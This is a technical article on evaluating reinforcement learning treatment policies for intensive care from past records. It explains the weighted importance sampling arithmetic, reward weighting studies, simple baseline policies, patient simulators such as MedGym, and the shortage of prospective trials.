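Even if everyone agreed on the scoring reward, researchers would still have to estimate the value of a policy that nobody has followed. Weighted importance sampling does this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the policy:

1. For each decision, divide the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that clinicians would choose it.
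2. Multiply these ratios over the patient's whole record to get her weight.
3. Multiply each patient's return by her weight, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the weights.

If the new policy always recommends a single treatment, the top of each ratio is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so one mismatch removes the patient from the estimate. Here are four invented patients with two decisions each:

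| Patient | Clinicians' probability of each recorded treatment | Matches the new policy | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.4 | Both times | 5 | +100 |
| 2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | Both times | 50 | −100 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 0.3 | Once | 0 | +100 |
| 4 | 0.6 and 0.5 | Never | 0 | +100 |

The estimate is (5 × 100 − 50 × 100)/55, or about −82. If patient 2 had lived, it would have been +100. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, is only 1.2 patients. Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the total weight, which gives −1,125, although no return can be below −100. Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces some bias.

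Patient 2 has such a large weight because clinicians rarely chose her treatments. Researchers have to use a model to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment, and Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *Position* that the model's errors tended to be largest where these probabilities were smallest. If the true probability of her first treatment were 0.05 instead of 0.1, her weight would double.

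Few long records match a policy at every decision. If clinicians agree with a policy on 80% of decisions, independently each time, only 5.5% of patients will match it through 13 decisions. In a 2018 sepsis study, Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of only 25 of 3,855 test patients had nonzero weight. Their records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, so these patients were also unusual. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

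The patients whose care matches a terrible policy can make it look good. In the same study, never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to beat every other policy under one weighted estimator, because the patients who had received neither were less ill. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a similar problem with policies that withhold treatment from critical patients. Clinicians almost always treat these patients, so those who died despite treatment get weights near zero when such a policy is evaluated, and their deaths barely affect the estimate. The researchers decided not to use off-policy evaluation.

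Gottesman and colleagues suggest letting a policy recommend several treatments with different probabilities, so that more patients count toward the estimate of how well it performs. They also advise keeping policies close to current practice. Both make the estimate more reliable, but staying close to current practice also limits how much a policy can improve on it.

### More precise estimates of something else

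With intermediate rewards, an estimate can use more of the records. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward using only the decisions up to that point. With 80% agreement at each decision, 51% of patients match for the first three decisions, which cover 12 hours. In a group of 3,855, an estimate of how lactate changes over that time would draw on nearly 2,000 patients, and an estimate of survival after 13 decisions on about 200.

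The first estimate is more precise, but it is an estimate of lactate rather than survival. Adding lactate to the scoring reward reduces the variance partly by replacing survival with an outcome that is easier to estimate. A potential-based reward would avoid this substitution because it doesn't change the true ranking of policies.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how an intermediate reward can make a doubtful gain look convincing. The study used data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients and a policy that chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins. The main reward depended on disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Importance sampling was useless because its effective sample size was 0.21%, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict returns.

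| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| With predicted prognosis subtracted from both parts | 0.0025 | 0.29 |

Adding the intermediate penalty made the gain larger and apparently far more certain, though the new gain of 0.0101 equals only about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale. Most of this gain disappeared when Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on arrival. Rhee concludes that the reward contained information about how ill patients were on arrival, which the evaluation wrongly counted as a benefit of treatment.

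A prediction made from the patient's condition on arrival doesn't depend on the treatment that follows, so subtracting it shifts the true value of every policy by the same amount and can't change the true gap between them. The gap probably shrank because the model's estimates were wrong or because training produced a different policy. The adjusted reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which could have changed the result too. Whatever the cause, a p-value of 0.0002 did not make the original gap reliable.

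### Scoring ventilation policies under six weightings

If the weights are uncertain, researchers can vary them and check whether a policy still looks good. Roggeveen and colleagues did this in 2024 with 1,118 intensive-care admissions of Dutch COVID-19 patients. Every hour, their program chose the oxygen concentration and the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out. The intermediate reward depended on oxygen levels and dead space, and the terminal reward depended on death, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital.

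They weighted the intermediate part of the reward against the terminal part by factors of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and trained 69,120 models. Each model produced two policies. The "greedy" policy always recommended the setting with the highest estimated value. The "king-knight" policy, named after the chess pieces, could move only one step up or down from the patient's current settings and could recommend stopping ventilation only from certain settings. If the patient was not on the ventilator, it could choose anything.

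Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in the first round of evaluation. The researchers then scored each of these under the other five weightings of the reward's two parts, a step they call cross off-policy evaluation. Only 9,635 passed, so 44% failed when the weighting changed. The researchers selected the best 100 for clinical inspection.

This is a useful way to eliminate policies, but it tests only the weights, because all six rewards contain the same components. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that each component has to reflect something clinically desirable on its own. If the program had used the oxygen term with the sign printed in their appendix, all six rewards would have had the same fault.

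The six scores also come from the same patients. With so many policies to choose from, some will score well by chance, and the same chance results can still favor them when the weights change. The average admission lasted 12.8 days, or about 307 hourly decisions. Even with 95% agreement at each decision, only about one patient in seven million would match a policy throughout. The researchers used an estimator called MAGIC, which combines importance sampling with a model's predictions. Over stays this long, it probably relied heavily on the model.

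One model scored well under all the weightings, but clinical inspection showed that it was biased against a particular combination of high pressure and high oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues say this bias could rule the model out for clinical use. They also note that limiting changes to one step can block a better treatment when a patient needs a large change quickly.

Training all the models took about a week on one machine with two graphics cards. The human work was harder to scale. Roggeveen and colleagues write that their method relies heavily on experts to define the reward's components, and that clinical evaluation takes a lot of labor and time, though they still consider it essential. They also suggest choosing the components' weights with patients, since some care more about survival and others about quality of life.

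### Rewards that past records can test

Another approach is to check the reward before relying on the policy it produces. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward *admissible* if its best policy passes two tests. The policy's estimated value must be reasonably close to that of past care, above or below, and the records must allow a fairly precise estimate of it:

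1/Δc ≤ clinicians' value / policy's value ≤ Δc

lower confidence bound ≥ (1 − Δe) × policy's value

The designer chooses the two limits, Δc and Δe. The first test is based on a suspicion that if a policy is very unlike past care, the designer has usually forgotten something. If the proposed reward fails either test, an algorithm looks for the weights closest to the proposed ones that pass both.

The researchers applied this to taking patients off a ventilator, using 6,883 admissions from MIMIC-III. The reward's three terms covered time on the ventilator, reinsertion of the breathing tube, and abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator. They set Δc to 1.8 and Δe to 0.4, so the lower confidence bound had to be at least 60% of the estimated value.

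| Terms in the proposed reward | Adjusted weights (time, reintubation, vital signs) | Effective sample size before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the ventilator only | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 | 8 | 14 |
| Reintubation only | −0.07, 0.77, 0.16 | 304 | 352 |
| Vital signs only | 0.15, −0.21, 0.66 | 32 | 37 |
| All three equally | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 | 16 | 33 |

The effective sample size rose every time, but in three of the four cases it was still below 40 out of 3,883 test admissions. The reward weights matter more than the adjustment, since rewarding only the avoidance of reintubation gave a policy close enough to past care to evaluate on hundreds of patients, while rewarding only time on the ventilator did not.

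A reward can pass both tests and still be a bad goal. In the third row, the adjusted weight on reintubation is negative, so putting the tube back in earns a bonus instead of a penalty. The method also reproduces clinicians' habits. Prasad and colleagues say that clinicians tend to keep patients on the ventilator too long, and the admissible weights clustered around rewards that favored this prolonged ventilation.

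### Agreement with clinicians

Several studies of sepsis, vasopressin and sedation tested whether patients did better when their treatment matched the policy, so they did not need a reward to score the policy. But illness severity can make even a harmful policy look good on this measure.

Suppose 1,000 mildly ill patients receive no vasopressor and 5% die, while 1,000 severely ill patients receive one and 30% die, though 40% would have died without it. A policy of never giving vasopressors matches the clinicians' decisions for the first group but not the second. Mortality is therefore 5% among patients whose treatment matched the policy and 30% among the rest. This comparison makes the policy look good, even though following it would cause 100 more deaths.

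Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They plotted mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose a learned policy recommended. The curve was U-shaped, and mortality was lowest where the two doses matched. They also got U-shaped curves when they replaced the learned policy with random treatment or no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

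The way they grouped doses contributed to this. A few patients received very large doses, so the lowest four of the five dose levels were close to zero on the plot's scale. Unless a policy recommended the top level, its curve mostly showed how much drug the patient had received, and sicker patients receive more. A policy that never treats is therefore a harder control to beat than the random policy Tan and colleagues used.

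### When random treatment beats clinicians

Luo and colleagues argue that every study should include simple policies, such as random doses, no treatment or the maximum dose for everyone, to check the evaluation method. They compared ten policies, including these three, on MIMIC-III sepsis patients. They ran 17,550 evaluations, using three rewards (survival alone, SOFA with lactate and survival, and NEWS2), nine measures and 13 patient groups.

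The table gives some of the results under the NEWS2 reward, where values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' value, calculated directly from their patients' records, was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | With bootstrapping | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 |
| No treatment | −4.58 | −5.76 | −1.55 |
| Maximum dose for everyone | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 |
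| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 |

Under weighted importance sampling, random doses scored higher than both clinicians and conservative Q-learning. With bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on resampled patients, random doses only tied with clinicians. The doubly robust method, which combines importance sampling with a model, gave the most absurd result, rating every policy, even the maximum dose for everyone, far above clinicians.

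The best algorithm also depended on the reward. The deep Q-network performed best most often under NEWS2, and conservative Q-learning did under survival alone. Under the SOFA and lactate reward, a program that imitated clinicians performed best more often than any reinforcement learning method. Conservative Q-learning still did better than imitation in some groups of patients, so Luo and colleagues don't conclude that reinforcement learning is useless here. But when a study reports only one algorithm, one reward and one estimator, its conclusion could depend largely on those choices.

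### What a simulator can settle

In a simulator, researchers can run a policy and observe the outcomes, so they can train it on one reward and score it on another without importance sampling. They can also check the evaluation methods. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) did this with 50 sets of 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. Its method supplements the records with estimates of what would have happened under other treatments. In the ideal case, its ranking of policies had a correlation of 0.995 with the true ranking. *EpiCare*, another simulator, tests five offline learning methods and five ways of evaluating them.

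MedGym, which Wang and colleagues released in June 2026, simulates individual patients. They fitted a separate model to each of 770 patients from MIMIC-III, combining simplified physiological equations with a neural network. A policy sets oxygen, vasopressor and fluid doses, and can also set how long to wait before the next decision.

MedGym reports organ failure and lactate separately, so researchers can see when a policy improves one at the expense of the other, which a single combined score could hide. Among policies trained on groups of similar patients, letting the program choose its own timing lowered the average SOFA score slightly, from 7.23 to 7.16, but it also reduced the share of time with lactate below 4 mmol/L from 91% to 88%. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients.

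MedGym's reward is a questionable choice for sepsis. Blood pressure isn't among the simulated measurements, so the cardiovascular part of the SOFA score depends only on the vasopressor dose. The 60-year-old woman with pneumonia, whose blood pressure is 56, would get the best possible cardiovascular score if nobody treated her. The simulator doesn't include death either, so it can show whether a policy lowers this version of SOFA but not whether more patients would live. ICU-Sepsis includes survival but represents each patient much more crudely.

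Both simulators are built from observational records, and their predictions are least reliable for treatments that clinicians rarely gave. Wang and colleagues note that checking MedGym against another set of hospital records would not fix this, because those records would also lack the outcomes of treatments nobody gave. They describe MedGym as a benchmark for comparing algorithms, not a validated model of real patients.

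### Prospective trials

A trial would avoid this circularity, because researchers could choose the outcome in advance and count it in real patients, but few researchers have run one. A systematic review, *Does reinforcement learning improve outcomes for critically ill* (2024), found no study in which reinforcement learning had improved patients' outcomes in intensive care. Every study it covered reported that the learned policy beat clinicians, but all of them relied on retrospective off-policy evaluation. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho likewise note in a 2026 review of randomized trials, *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, that most work on such tools develops models rather than testing them prospectively.

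As of December 2026, no trial appears to have shown that a learned policy for sepsis, heparin or sedation saves lives. The prospective studies closest to these problems are:

| Study | Status | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues' propofol controller | Completed in 15 healthy volunteers | Distance from the target bispectral index |
| AI Clinician, passive evaluation | Registered as enrolling | +100 or −100 for 90-day survival, in the original system |
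| AI Clinician XP2 | Registered as not yet enrolling | The same, in the original system |

Imperial College London's two AI Clinician studies, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* and *AI Clinician XP2*, are both observational. *AI Clinician XP2* is to run the system in real time in intensive care. The studies could show whether the software works with live data, but without random assignment they can't establish whether its advice saves lives. The vasopressin trial in Utah and Idaho doesn't test the learned rule.

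None of these studies compares two rewards. To do that, researchers would have to randomize patients between policies trained on different rewards, and only patients for whom the policies disagree would provide information. Detecting a fall in mortality from 13% to 12% would require about 34,000 patients. If the policies disagreed for only a fifth of patients, a one-point benefit in that group would be only 0.2 percentage points across the whole trial, which would then need about 25 times as many patients. Enrolling only patients for whom the policies disagree would bring the number back to about 34,000, still more than five times the size of NICE-SUGAR.
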